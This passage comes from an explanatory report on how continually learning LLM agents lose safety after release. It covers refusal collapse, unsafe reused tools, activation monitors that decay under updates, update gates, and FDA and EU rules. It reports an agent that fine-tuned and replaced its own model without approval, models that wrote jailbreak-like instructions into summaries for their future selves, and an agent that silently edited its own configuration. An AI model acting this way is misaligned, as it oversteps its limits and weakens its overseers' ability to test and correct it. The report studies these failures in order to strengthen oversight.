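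This collapse was sudden, unlike the common picture of small losses that add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if safety falls by 1% in each generation, it will be about 40% lower after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). The calculation assumes that every generation loses the same proportion, but the agents of Zhao and colleagues lost safety quickly at first and then mostly levelled off. Of the results here, the gradual decline under self-training fits the calculation best. A sudden change is harder to catch, because an agent that passes a test in round 50 can fail badly in round 60.

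### Unsafe tools and a workflow that stops refusing

Agents can save the programs they write and reuse them later. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first wrote a tool to unpack an ordinary archive, then had to unpack one that might contain a file designed to overwrite part of the system. The second task was safe only if the tool, or the agent using it, checked where each file would go.

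Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The paper's introduction says over 76%, but in its detailed results only the worst model, GPT-4o, reached 76%. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was unsafe in 56% of cases. Some of these failures may be ordinary insecure programming, since an agent that wrote new code for the second task could have made the same mistake.

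Reusing a tool also causes problems when it suits one job but not the next. In another example, an agent wrote a program that removed names and phone numbers from customer data. It later used the same program on medical records, leaving in patients' ages and postal codes, which can help identify them.

Agents did even worse with tools from the internet. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to package them as tools. Of the six models tested, Qwen3-235B refused most often, at 7.3% of the time, while GPT-4o refused 0.3% of the time. Because the malicious code was planted, this result mostly shows agents trusting what they find, rather than learning going wrong by itself. Agents were also told to rely mainly on each project's description and use the code only for reference, which made the malicious parts easier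 to miss.

The last experiment changed only the workflow. A program called AFlow tried different ways of using Qwen2.5-72B to solve coding problems and kept the most successful one. Instead of giving one answer, the model now gave three and chose among them. Accuracy on the coding problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

The extra attempts could explain much of this drop even if the model were no more willing to write malware than before. Suppose each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow returns a refusal only if all three attempts refuse. If the attempts were independent, the chance of a refusal would be

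0.363³ = 0.048, or 4.8%

This is close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, so the match may be partly luck. But Shao and colleagues found that the selection step favoured detailed answers, and a working attack contains more detail than a refusal.

### How much the fixes restored

The researchers tried a simple fix for each kind of learning. For self-training, they trained the model further on 1,000 examples that favoured safe answers over unsafe ones. For both memory tests, they told the agent to use its memories only as reference and make its own decision. For the workflow, they added an instruction at the selecting step to avoid harmful answers. The table's last column shows how much of the lost safety each fix recovered.

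| What changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After the fix | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (general, 7 billion) | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Coding notes | Malware refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Records of ratings | Unsafe shortcuts | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow | Malware refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The fix for self-training recovered the largest share of the lost safety, but that loss was also the smallest, and the fix required safety examples from outside the system. The warning about coding notes barely reduced the agent's performance, and the agent still solved 60% of the software problems. Deleting the notes would restore the original refusals, since the weights never changed, but the agent would also lose what it had learned.

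A warning helped most with downloaded tools. When the instructions told agents to check whether a project was safe, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.7% to 68.5%. Both models still did not refuse almost a third of the malicious projects. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers suggest an automatic scan before saving a tool and another safety check before reusing it, but they have not tested either check.

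*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly found no protection that worked consistently. Most of the models it tested misevolved through memory or tools.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

Most of the models in Shao's study are now more than a year old. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5, as personal assistants with access to a fictional person's email, calendar, finances and health records. An agent first handled ordinary requests and used the feedback to revise its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched off learning and gave it tasks where its new habits might be harmful.

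For example, an assistant might learn to combine a calendar entry, an email and an insurance record to help someone prepare for a medical appointment. If it took the same thorough approach to a request from that person's employer, it could reveal private health information. Every test task had a safe solution.

Each learning agent had a partner that started out identical but did not learn. This pairing helped trace individual safety failures to particular updates, whereas Shao's study compared only average safety before and after learning. The learning agents completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison. They also had safety failures that their partners did not, which a judge traced to something they had learned. These failures occurred with all three models and all three kinds of update.

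These results show that newer models can misevolve, but not how often they do. The researchers rewrote each task up to five times to find failures. They also selected initial test tasks that the non-learning agent could complete safely, so that agent's clean record is partly due to the design. All the judging depended on one model, Kimi K2.5.

A safer starting model may still help. In the fixed-notes version of the browser test by Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out 17% of harmful tasks without notes and 23% with them, while each of the other six models carried out at least 37% even without notes. In the household test, however, Claude had the highest unsafe rate of the seven without notes.

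### An agent that retrained itself during maintenance

In the experiments so far, researchers set up the learning process. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the security company Irregular, describes a coding agent that chose to retrain a model without being told to. The agent and an application it maintained ran on the same openly available model.

The application translated ordinary requests into "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented, and it got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the application work. The agent decided that the model was the problem, fine-tuned it, and installed the new version. This changed both the application and all future copies of the agent.

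The decision made engineering sense, because the model had never learned kelp. But the instructions didn't mention training, and nobody had separately approved a new model. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the update.

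Irregular also showed that such an update could remove a refusal the model had learned, or store sensitive information that the model later reproduced without the source. Both changes affected every service that used the model. The researchers had given the agent everything it needed to replace the model, so the result is most relevant to organisations that run their own models and give agents similar access.

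### Could the goals themselves change?

A model may refuse less because it puts more weight on following instructions or copies a pattern from its notes, without having acquired new goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post in a series on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent's goals could also change as it learns after release, and describes three ways this might happen.

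One way that learning can weaken safety training is through rewards that nobody chose with safety in mind. Developers can remove training tasks that encourage bad behaviour, but an agent that learns on the job gets whatever rewards the job provides. A sales job, for example, may reward manipulation. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they are paid by the hour. The refund experiment shows that ratings can change behaviour in this way. In a better-known result, called emergent misalignment, models trained on insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated areas. Neither result shows that ordinary work gives an agent a lasting new goal, because the refund agent would return to normal without its records, and researchers chose the harmful examples in the insecure code case.

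The post expresses cautious optimism that better character training, which aims to give a model stable values and personality, will make such changes less likely. A company could repeat a little of this training every day before putting an updated model back into use. Shao's repair of the self-trained model offers modest support for this, since a small amount of safety training recovered most of a small loss. Shao did not test whether the same approach would work after months of learning.

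Reflection could also weaken safety training. An agent might notice that honesty and helpfulness sometimes conflict, and decide that one should always come first. It might even replace many values with one simple principle, as some people do when they adopt utilitarianism. The post calls this value systematization. If the agent saves its conclusion as a note or trains on it, that conclusion can affect everything it does later.

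This is conjecture, and the post acknowledges that other researchers disagree. One objection is that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. The post argues that planning often involves questioning smaller goals, so an agent will probably acquire the habit and may apply it to larger ones. It also points out that developers may encourage reflection. Anthropic, for example, writes in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them.

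Such reflection could also improve an agent's values. It might lead the agent to care more about animals, or to act sensibly in situations its developers never considered. The post argues that some such refinement will be desirable and even necessary. But the same process could lead to a principle that almost everyone would reject, and nobody can yet predict which will happen.

Goals might also spread through memory that copies of an agent share. If one copy saves a conclusion, the others can read and adopt it. The post cites an argument by Alex Mallen that a goal of influencing future copies could spread this way more easily than harmless goals, because an agent with that goal has a reason to write persuasive notes for those copies.

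There is some evidence that models can pass instructions on in this way. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries that carry a long task from one context to the next. In one training run of an unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries that resembled jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions). At least one false instruction changed later behaviour. This shows that a summary can carry unwanted instructions forward, but not that a lasting goal has spread among deployed agents.

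All three routes are less dangerous if people can read what an agent has learned and limit how far it can change from the version they tested. This is easier when the agent learns by writing text notes than when it learns by changing its weights. But text files are easy to copy, so an agent could pass on everything it had learned without access to its weights. The post still describes unreadable shared memory as the greater danger.

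## How can people test and monitor a system that keeps changing?

Developers do most of their safety testing before release. They run benchmarks on a finished version, have testers try to make it misbehave, and treat the results as a description of the system in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this approach, called snapshot evaluation, assumes the system will behave the same way next month as it does today, and the same way for every user. Both assumptions are reasonable for a model with frozen weights and no memory.

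### How a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malware. Later, some users object to its refusals, saying they are security professionals, and many of them are. CodeBot learns that complying usually satisfies people, so it refuses less often. Its conversations with security researchers also teach it more about attacks. After six months, the original test results no longer describe what it refuses or what it can do. Copies that learn separately would also diverge, so one at a security company might behave quite differently from one at a school.

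CodeBot is hypothetical, but Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured a similar effect in agents that save notes. They simulated a medical office and a university registrar's office, and used real emails from the energy company Enron. Counting mistakes over time would have misled them. On one Enron mailbox, violations accumulated even for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

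They therefore kept the test the same and changed only the memory. After every 200 interactions, they gave the agent a fixed set of 40 requests twice, once with a read-only copy of its memory and once with none. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with memory but safe without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to a saved note. In one of their examples, details of Patient A's diabetes treatment end up in a reply to Patient B.

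In the two simulated offices, the violation rate reached about 30% to 50% for memory systems that search widely through old material. It often stayed between 10% and 20% for a system that kept only recent material. The researchers warn that some of their tests used requests chosen because they caused trouble, which exaggerates the effect. With randomly chosen requests, the violation rate also rose but was lower.

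The software around a model also affects how it behaves. With 20,000 tokens of routine notes, GPT-5.4 exposed passwords or similar secrets in 10% of tests on one agent platform and 30% on another.

### Monitors expire too

Developers also monitor systems in use, but they tune the monitors on the released version. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that such a monitor may miss new kinds of failure and flag requests the system has since learned to handle.

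A common way to monitor a model is with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states and flags requests that look harmful. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, then changed the models without updating the probes. Storing the weights with less precision, which reduces the memory a model needs, lowered a probe's AUROC (a measure of how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones) by five points or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. The information the probes needed was usually still in the hidden states, but its position had changed. In a targeted test of repairs, a realignment that needed little computation and no labelled examples fixed all 111 failures.

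A monitor's false alarm rate can also change sharply while its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a service with 100,000 harmless requests a day, that would mean about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one, yet the AUROC never changed by more than 0.6 points.

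This can happen because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. If harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Suppose an update raises every score, for harmless and harmful prompts alike, by 1.3 standard deviations. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the threshold is now 1.03 standard deviations above the new average and flags 15% of harmless prompts. A developer can fix this by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. This restored the false alarm rate in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase.

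A monitor's confidence is a poor guide to whether it still works. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) shifted a model's internal representations by about 2%. The AUROC of a toxic-comment classifier fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. The shifts were artificial, so the experiment does not show how often real updates do this much damage.

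In all three studies, people or simulations made the changes. A system that fine-tuned itself every night would probably cause the same problems more often, even if each update were smaller, and someone would have to recheck its monitors just as often.

### The cost of testing every version

Suppose a released system gives harmful answers to 1% of test requests, and its developer wants to know if learning has raised this to 2%. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. The number of tests for each version is

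n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the significance level and the power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 tests. The developer would expect 23 harmful answers from the original version and 46 from the changed one.

If 10,000 copies each learn something different every day, testing them all takes 23 million tests a day, which would cost $230,000 at one cent per test. Even if no copy had changed, about 500 a day would appear to have changed by chance. Rarer harms take more tests to detect. Detecting a rise in a harm's rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 tests per version.

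The developer could test 100 randomly chosen copies each day. If 1% of all copies had become unsafe, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one unsafe copy, but it would not identify the others. Testing takes much less work if all copies share the same updates, because 2,300 tests then cover every copy, but a bad update also reaches all of them.

### Testing the path instead of the version

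Pacchiardi and colleagues say that testing after every learning step would be ideal but is infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt to each user. They propose studying behavioural trajectories, meaning how a system's abilities and tendencies change as it learns.

A system's full internal state is too large to compare with another system's, so one proposal is to summarise it in a behavioural profile, much as psychologists describe people by their traits rather than their genes and life histories. The profile covers capabilities, such as how far ahead the system can plan, and propensities, such as how often it refuses or how honest it is. It leaves out the facts the system has stored and the tools it can use. These matter too, because an agent's risk of leaking a password depends on whether it has one, as well as on how honest and careful it is.

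Before release, evaluators would run copies of the system through many long simulated histories in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Some histories would follow a script. In others, simulated users would react to what the system did, or the system would choose its own next activity. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning, measure the profile, then let the history continue.

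Simulating many histories of ordinary use would show how often they lead to an unsafe profile. If 12 of 1,000 histories did, the estimated rate would be 1.2%. If none did, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 30 of 10,000 deployed copies, even if the simulated histories closely resembled real ones.

Developers could also use the histories to train predictive monitors. Given a system's current state and the inputs it is likely to receive, a monitor would forecast the system's later profile and estimate the forecast's uncertainty. Developers could then focus testing on copies with worrying forecasts.

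Parts of this already exist. The experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues is a small version of the sandbox, and *AgingBench*, described in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), follows agents for 50 to 200 sessions. The same team that ran the sandbox experiment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, also built a monitor that reads a request and the notes an agent has retrieved for it, then predicts whether the answer will be unsafe. It caught 97% of violations in the medical office and 98% in the registrar's office, but its published scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false. It also predicts only the next answer, which is much easier than predicting how an agent will behave after another month of learning.

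### What could make forecasting fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge two basic obstacles, one of which is that tiny differences between copies of a system may grow, as they do in the weather. If the gap between two copies doubled every session, a difference of 0.001 would exceed 1 after ten sessions. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three or four sessions. Finding one pair that diverged this way would show that the problem exists, but no number of pairs that stayed close could rule it out.

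The other obstacle is that a system may settle into any one of several stable patterns of behaviour, called attractors. Every sandbox run could end in a harmless pattern even if a rare sequence of events, which the runs didn't include, would lead to a harmful one. Users can make a pattern harder to leave by rewarding it. A system might also act differently if it recognised that it was in a sandbox.

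It isn't known how serious these obstacles are for real agents, but one result is mildly encouraging. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the order of past interactions, violations still increased with the amount of memory in several designs, although the effect shrank a lot in one of them. Average trends may therefore be predictable even if individual histories are not.

Developers could also choose learning methods that are easier to forecast. A contractive update rule, for example, shrinks the differences between copies of a system. If it halved the gap between two copies every session, a gap of 1 would fall to about 0.001 after ten sessions. An intrinsic reward for curiosity leads a system into situations it would otherwise never reach, so testers see more of what it can become, but it also makes the system's behaviour more sensitive to small differences. A system rewarded for avoiding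 surprise is steadier but may get stuck in a bad pattern.

Pacchiardi and colleagues answer several objections:

- Existing output filters may be enough. They reply that filters can catch plainly harmful text but may miss new abilities, or notice them too late.
- Evaluators already fine-tune and attack models before release to see what they could become. The reply is that this ignores the particular experiences a system will have in use.
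- Older research on online learning tests a system after every step. They respond that this works for a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general assistant that learns separately from each user.
- Users can already build so many kinds of agent that nobody can test them all. They agree, and see this as another reason to study trajectories.
- It may be impossible to build a general-purpose learner that avoids both obstacles. They say only experiments can settle this.

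The last reply is fair, but it means the proposal could fail. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments of its own.

### Losing the last word

Developers of ordinary models apply their safety measures last. Once the weights are frozen, nothing the model reads can permanently undo its safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that learning after release removes it, because the agent's most recent training then comes from the work it does.

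Earlier tests become less informative as a system changes. Automated tools can test a new model in thousands of scenarios, but an agent in use may have months of memories that the new model lacked. Developers could write artificial memories for the test, but it is hard to imitate months of connected events, in which a decision in March leads to a complaint in May.

Learning after release also weakens data filtering. Developers can remove dangerous material, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, from a model's training text. A frozen model might still find the material online, but it can absorb only a limited amount at once. An agent that keeps what it learns could study the subject for weeks. Developers could also filter what the agent learns after release, but a malicious user could supply the material in small pieces that each look harmless. If the agent stores what it learns as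 text, a filter can check that text as well as what the agent reads.

According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents with unlimited, unreadable updates, and may instead use them mostly internally and release snapshots as often as they can test them. Developers would then still have final control over the public version, but not over the agent their own staff use.

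### Are open-ended systems unpredictable by design?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-ended systems, which keep producing new things indefinitely, are "intrinsically unpredictable", so people have only a limited ability to anticipate harm from them.

The argument starts from a definition with two conditions. Let L(t, u) be the average error of an observer who has watched the system until time t and predicts what it will produce at time u. The system is novel if, for an observer who stops watching at t, every later product is followed by one that is harder to predict:

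for every u > t there is a v > u with L(t, v) > L(t, u)

It is learnable if watching longer always helps. For t < u < v,

L(u, v) < L(t, v)

The claim of unpredictability depends on the novelty condition, which describes an observer who has stopped watching. Even for that observer, the condition implies only that predictions get worse. The errors could keep growing without ever reaching 2, as in the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on.

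The learnability condition, by contrast, requires that watching the system for longer improves predictions of it. Suppose an observer who stopped watching on day 10 would have an error of 5 when predicting day 100. Someone who had watched until day 99 would have a smaller error, but the definition doesn't specify how much smaller, so it could be 1 or 4.9. People who keep watching might therefore predict the system well, or hardly better than those who stopped.

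The risk from a system depends on what it can affect as well as on how novel its behaviour is. A program that keeps inventing melodies need not be dangerous, because even though nobody can predict the next one, it will predictably be a melody. An agent with access to email and a shell (a program for running commands) is riskier because some of the new things it could do are harmful.

The argument supports the narrower conclusion that a single test before release becomes less informative the longer an open-ended system runs. It doesn't show that continuous oversight must fail, and Sheth and colleagues themselves recommend such oversight. They suggest that lightweight monitors could screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more resource-intensive ones, and that the overseers should keep learning too. They also propose limiting how much each thing the system produces may differ from the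 last.

### Five ways to keep control

| Method | What it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Readable notes | A false or harmful lesson | Time to read them; some skills are hard to write down |
| Limits on drift | A large change in measured behaviour | Repeated testing; lost learning |
| Approval before an update | An update that fixes one thing and breaks another | Delay and computation |
| Return to an earlier version | Nothing by itself, but it can undo damage someone has found | Storage; good lessons lost with the bad |
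| Inspection of the meta-controller | A bad rule about when or what to learn | Building a separate controller that people can read |

#### Readable notes

An agent's notes help people monitor it only if someone reads them. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the agent's own configuration file. The file was plain text, but nobody noticed the change in behaviour for two weeks.

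*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's notes can also drift from the truth as it repeatedly condenses them. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, one employee's severance payment was £15,000 and another's was £25,000. The agent summarised this as a rule that European staff receive between £15,000 and £25,000, then promised a third employee £20,000. A person who read the summary could easily have missed the problem, because both figures were real.

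#### Limits on drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with automatic retesting if it exceeds that distance. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Suppose the limit allows a model's answers to change on 2% of a fixed set of requests, and 1% of the requests ask for malware. The model could go from refusing all the malware requests to answering all of them and still be within the limit. A separate limit for each important behaviour would catch this, but only for behaviours that someone thought to list.

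The Initiative also proposes keeping safety behaviour in a stable part of the system while another part learns. It says neither idea is fully developed, and there is little evidence for either.

#### Approval before an update takes effect

Approval has the best evidence of the five. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote new rules for themselves after failures. Where possible, separate software tested each rule by replaying up to three similar failures and up to two sessions in which something had gone well. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rule had to raise its target score by at least 0.05 in one of the failures without lowering any score in any replayed session by 0.05 or more.

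The software rejected 383 rules after such replays. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the original failure but damaged something that used to work. A system that kept every rule that fixed the latest failure would have accepted all 211.

Testing rules one at a time did not catch problems that built up as rules accumulated. In one run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last. The agent began 0.017 points ahead of an identical agent without the system and ended 0.016 behind, although every rule had passed its test. The tests measured task performance, not safety. Across all runs, the system cost 1.72 times as much as the ordinary agent and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

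*Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report from the makers of a health assistant called Kicker, describes a test of the gate that checks new instructions before the assistant adopts them. The gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt risky instructions, 12 for failing safety checks and 8 for failing usefulness checks. When an update failed, the assistant kept its current instructions. The researchers wrote the updates to be risky, so the result does not show how the gate would treat ordinary ones. In a separate test on one model, a handwritten rule about the owner's permission worked as well as instructions that the system had repaired automatically.

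An agent that proposes enough updates will eventually get a useless one through by luck. If each useless update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) limits this by giving successive updates smaller shares of a fixed error budget, so later updates need stronger evidence to pass. For example, the first might get 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on, for a total of no more than 5%. The paper doesn't prove that its full method is safe when the agent chooses what to propose.

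Current products differ in how much approval they require. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), Google's Gemini CLI asks for approval before using automatically extracted memories, whereas Claude Code saves notes that users can inspect and edit. The survey recommends stricter checks for updates that affect more of the system. A note about one project may need only a quick check, while a change to a shared tool may need full tests and a way to reverse it.

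#### Return to an earlier version

Returning a model to an earlier version requires a saved copy of that version. Thirty daily versions of 10,000 copies of a model with 27 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, would take up about 16 petabytes. Saving only small adapters with 1.6% as many weights would reduce this to about 260 terabytes. Restoring an earlier version does not reverse what the agent did outside itself, such as sending an email.

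Deleting one bad lesson takes less work but is less reliable. The Kicker researchers deleted an itinerary from an assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone. After 11 minutes without activity, an entry reappeared, because the software still had the original material and the conversation and could extract it again. The system has a more thorough way to forget a person, which also clears summaries and cancels pending work, but this test did not cover it.

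*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs last once learning resumes, or on repairing everything that came from a bad update. For example, if an agent writes a tool because of a false note, deleting the note leaves the tool in place.

#### Inspection of the meta-controller

If a separate meta-controller like System M decided when a system learns, people could check its rules for dangerous ones before the system learned anything from them. For instance, a rule that starts learning whenever a user seems pleased could teach CodeBot to stop refusing requests. No one has tested this on a full system, because System M is only a proposal. In most current agents, the same model that does the work also decides what to save, so there is no separate table of rules to read.

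Researchers could instead monitor the model's internal features. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that if researchers knew which 50 features produced refusals, they could check those after every update and perhaps detect a change before it appeared in the model's behaviour. It acknowledges that methods for tracking such features as a model learns are not mature. The checks might also need regular realignment, because Duan's results suggest that fine-tuning often moves information within the hidden states.

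The tests and the update procedure also need protection, because an agent that can edit its own tests can get any update approved. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends that changes to either require approval from an authority that the update cannot modify or replace. Tayebati and colleagues assumed this separation in their experiments. Their agents could write rules but had no tools for editing the evaluator, the gate, the replayed cases or the record of approvals.

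## What do laws and company rules require when a system changes after release?

The most developed legal scheme for approving updates covers medical devices in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale, and a manufacturer must usually apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety. A manufacturer whose software improves with new data could therefore have to apply for every update. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to describe future changes in their application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without applying again.

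### The three parts of a plan

The agency's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains the three parts a plan should contain, and the version reissued in August 2025 kept all three. One hypothetical example in the guidance is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue.

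In a plan, the manufacturer first describes the modifications. For the X-ray software, the modifications would raise its sensitivity (the share of misplaced tubes it catches) to a stated figure and make it work with more X-ray machines. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the software, whether updates will install automatically, and whether they will differ between hospitals.

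The modification protocol then describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the new version. The test images must stay separate from the training images, and the manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails, the manufacturer does not install it and records the failure.

The protocol also compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Suppose each monthly update were allowed to score up to one point below the version before it. After a year, the device could be 12 points worse than the original even though every update had passed. Applying the same one-point limit to the comparison with the original prevents this.

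The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has gone through this process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the manufacturer checked that the new version did no worse than the old one within specific patient groups.

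### What falls outside a plan

A manufacturer cannot use a plan to change what a device is for. If the maker of the X-ray software retrained it on the same images to find collapsed lungs as well, the company would need to submit a new application, even if the new function were just as accurate.

In another FDA example, closer to self-directed learning, a monitor in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it under an authorised plan and notices that the new model can also predict instability before it starts. This could save lives, but the manufacturer must submit a new application to the FDA before offering the feature, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. A plan cannot cover unexpected discoveries, which are part of what makes a self-directed learner valuable.

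The manufacturer must also follow the agreed method. In a third example, a manufacturer makes a planned change to ventilator software but doesn't use the agreed standard for deciding which answers are right, so it has to apply again. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order.

The FDA says it will consider plans for devices that update themselves automatically, even continuously, and suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on these updates. *AEGIS* reports that, in practice, manufacturers generally lock devices that use machine learning once they are on the market. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an update plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

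The rules are also unclear when an AI model decides which update is best. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance sets no standards for language models used as judges. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how to evaluate a machine supervisor, but does not specify what evidence would justify a change that the supervisor selected. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such change.

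### How often manufacturers use plans

Few manufacturers have used the scheme. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers called this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and could not identify what was holding manufacturers back.

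*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher figure for 2024: 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. Fifteen of those were in radiology. However, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found only 34 radiology AI devices with plans through April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024. The studies must have counted differently, perhaps because the FDA's database often differs from its summaries of individual devices, as the radiology review found for 9 of the 34.

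That review also found that the public summaries didn't mention continuous monitoring or specify what drop in performance would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain this information, but outsiders can't use the summaries to check whether a manufacturer would notice a slow decline. *AEGIS* adds that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot show gradual decline, because manufacturers don't have to report it.

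### Learning systems under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main rules to high-risk systems, which include AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must complete a conformity assessment before sale to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

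Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rates graduates of one college as poor candidates. The employer stops hiring them, so the system never gets data on how well they would have done the job, just as the learner in the apple example could not find out whether an apple was good without eating it.

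Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be.

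Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and check that the system still complies.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the EU postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). For machinery, which includes many robots, equivalent duties will move into machinery law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

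Medical devices remain under the AI Act, but the European Commission can limit the Act's requirements where device law already covers them equally well. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, say the Commission must adopt these limits by 2 August 2027. Under current device law, an update can trigger a new assessment, and the cost often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change. In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding change plans like the FDA's to device law. Freyer and colleagues welcome this but say it would help only with changes that manufacturers can anticipate.

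### A scanner and an office agent

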